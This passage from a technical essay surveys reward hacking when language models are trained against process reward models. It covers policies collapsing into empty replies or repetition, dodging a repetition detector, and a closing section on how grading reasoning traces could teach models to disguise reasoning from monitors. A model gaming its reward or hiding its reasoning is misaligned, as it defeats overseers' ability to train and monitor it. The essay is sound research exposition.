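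| Wrong conversion | One at −0.8, three at +0.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Wrong conversion, padded with six restatements of the question | One at −0.8, nine at +0.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| "Thank you." | One at +0.9 | 0.9 | +0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a wrong trace padded with extra steps can score higher than a sound one. Using the minimum step score instead removes the benefit of padding, but a polite reply with no reasoning can then get the highest score because it contains no step that could be wrong.

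Both problems appeared in training. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen2.5 models. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get 0. The software approximates this by giving each step score r a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1. In the padded trace, the wrong conversion gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

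Training collapsed at step 25 when the PRM's scores were summed. One trace, about rotating a complex number, shows why. The PRM gave high scores to the opening lines about how to proceed and low scores to wrong calculations. Summing these scores made planning more likely and calculation less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead made every step in the trace less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong one.

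With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and matched the MATH-500 accuracy of training with a checker in about 30% as many steps. But at step 270, the answers suddenly got worse while the PRM's scores rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments that relied on the PRM alone. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot detect that the solution never comes.

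The policy can exploit even the baseline. Cheng and colleagues tried one version that penalised responses with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into a single enormous step. A PRM can do little with such a response, since it has no separate steps to compare.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

In *Stop Summation*, the PRM judged whether each step was correct, and the trainer had to decide how to turn those judgements into a reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which derives each step's reward from the predicted chance of success. The reward model estimates h, the chance that a step puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. The reward for that step is log(1 − h). As in LeCun's formula, the chance of success is a product over all steps, here of 1 − h, so the rewards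 add up to its logarithm.

No step can receive a reward above 0, so padding cannot make up for an error. Suppose h is 1% for a sound step or a restatement and 90% for the wrong conversion. The total reward is then −0.04 for the sound pump trace and −2.33 for the trace with the wrong conversion. Adding six restatements to the latter lowers its total to −2.39. CRM's training treats every step in a trace with a right answer as acceptable, so a repaired error does not necessarily lower the total. For the same reason, CRM learns to accept the flawed steps in false positives.

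Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward models and without a checker. With an ordinary PRM, and with PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a solution, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The traces filled up with repetition. In one, the model sets up the sum of an arithmetic sequence and then writes "Sum of the first 9 terms:" again and again. With CRM, accuracy kept improving. The table gives the average accuracy of the trained policies over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

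| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PQM | 36.6% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| PURE, without a checker | 42.2% |
| Checker only | 43.7% |
| CRM, without a checker | 48.5% |

PURE is a fairer comparison than the ordinary PRM, because Cheng and colleagues had already shown that summing PRM scores leads to collapse. CRM's 4.9-point lead over the checker is also less certain than it looks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy trained with CRM was right 43.3% of the time, but adding a checker to CRM lowered this to 33.3%, which suggests that luck plays a large part in these scores. Without AIME 2024, the lead falls to 3.2 points.

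The explanation for CRM's stability is incomplete too. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also caps each step's reward at 0, but with that reward the responses got shorter and reward hacking began. Rewarding 1 − h instead of its logarithm failed in the same way. Nothing in the formula prevents CRM from giving "Thank you." a low h, in which case that reply would receive close to the maximum reward. The experiment is good evidence that CRM resisted hacking for longer than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that it would continue to do so with more training.

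### Random errors and systematic errors

The harm done by a wrong score depends on whether the policy can learn to produce it. In the earlier example of 80 attempts at the pump problem, accurate rewards of 1 and 0 gave a net push of −6 on the conversion error. Suppose 35 of those 80 scores are wrong.

If every trace has the same 35-in-80 chance of a reversed score, the average push shrinks to −0.75 but still discourages the error. Reversing scores at random with probability q multiplies the average push by 1 − 2q, which here is one eighth. Training can make up for the weaker signal, but it needs at least 64 times as many traces. If the 35 reversed scores instead all go to traces that make the conversion error and carry on, the push becomes +11.5. Training then makes the error more common, and adding traces makes this outcome more certain.

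Random errors in preference labels have a similarly mild effect. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model. The best gold reward still grew roughly as √log M, although the fit was slightly worse.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested wrong rewards in reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a checker rather than a learned reward model. For a randomly chosen share of 2,048 training problems, they replaced the right answer with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the checker rewarded the same mistake every time on those problems.

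With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean rewards. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, but Llama models got worse in both fields once 50% were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph problems. When Llama was trained on mathematics, its reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answers, so the model was evidently memorising the wrong answers.

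A model can learn even when most of its rewards are for wrong answers, plausibly because wrong answers to different problems have little in common, while right ones share methods that carry over to new problems. The rewards may also have contributed less to the results than they seem to have. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as accurate ones, presumably because training brought out abilities the model already had.

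Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then used SFT on explicit reasoning traces. After this preparation, the model improved during reinforcement learning even with 70% of the answers wrong, which it had not done before. SFT on reasoning traces alone was not enough at that level of noise.

Rewards that a policy could control directly were much worse. One rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, and another rewarded confidence. The majority reward produced lasting gains only for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved in science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which guaranteed agreement. The confidence reward led to collapse in every setting.

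A learned reward model's errors are probably more like these failures than like random noise. A neural network gives similar scores to similar text, so if it overrates one confident but empty check, it will probably overrate the next one too. Robustness to randomly chosen wrong answers is therefore only limited evidence of robustness to a learned reward model's errors.

### Countermeasures and their limits

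Trainers can retrain the reward model on the policy's latest traces, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β · d · log k

In the earlier example, a single reward model leaves no gain at d = 12.2. Four stages would leave a gain of 6.8, well above the single model's peak of 1.8. Gao and colleagues derived this figure without running the experiment, and it assumes α and β stay the same from one stage to the next. Retraining also requires someone to judge the new traces correctly. If the human annotators or the labelling model misjudge the same kinds of traces as the old reward model, the new one will too.

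A penalty on KL divergence keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model has seen similar text. In the first table, a limit of about 1.2 on the KL divergence would have stopped training near 95% accuracy. But the reward model's scores rise throughout training, so the trainer needs some true labels to find where accuracy peaks. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty worked no better than stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

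The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. Raising a solution from one trace in a million to half of all traces requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats, whether the solution is an original proof or a trick that exploits an error in the reward model. A strict limit on KL divergence therefore blocks some of the rare solutions that reinforcement learning is supposed to find.

Checkers avoid this problem where they are available, which is why DeepSeek relied on them for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. They can help even when they cover few problems. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of their 8,000 problems and used the PRM on all of them. Training stayed about as stable as with a checker alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% when a checker scored every problem. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those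 5 points, but the other two models also gained about 3 and 4 points. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

A checker can also accept responses that damage the policy. In another run, with the PRM's rewards doubled, some long and highly repetitive responses ended in right answers and received full reward. Training collapsed within five steps after they appeared. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

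### Should the reward depend on the reasoning text?

A scorer that grades the reasoning trace can penalise false positives, but it also gives the model an incentive to change the text that people use to supervise it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out or disguise what would score badly, and its supervisors would lose that advantage. For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade reasoning traces during reinforcement learning.

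In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded reasoning text while training several models in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.4 Instant and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept its policy of not grading reasoning text because it still expects that enough of this grading would make the traces less informative.

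Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, broadly agreed about the incident, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have caused. This is some reassurance about a limited accident, but a process reward model applies the same kind of pressure deliberately throughout training. The methods that assign credit most precisely may therefore make a reasoning trace less useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

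A trainer can reduce this conflict by having the model write a complete solution after its trace and scoring only the solution. The reward model can then penalise gaps in a proof without grading the exploration that led to it. The separation is imperfect because the same parameters produce both texts, so habits learned in the solution may spread to the trace. The policy also gets no direct feedback on its exploratory steps, and has to learn which ones were worthwhile from the quality of the finished solution.

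The trace matters most if a policy begins to reason about its reward model. In the examples so far, the policy finds a blind spot by chance, and training reinforces exploiting it. Gao and colleagues call deliberate manipulation of a reward model "adversarial". They thought their models were too weak for it and warned that their curves might no longer hold once it occurs. One possible reason is that training barely reinforces a trick that appears in one trace in a million, whereas a policy that could infer what the reward model probably misses might use the trick in many traces from the start. Its plan might be readable in the trace, provided that training had never penalised the policy for writing such plans down.
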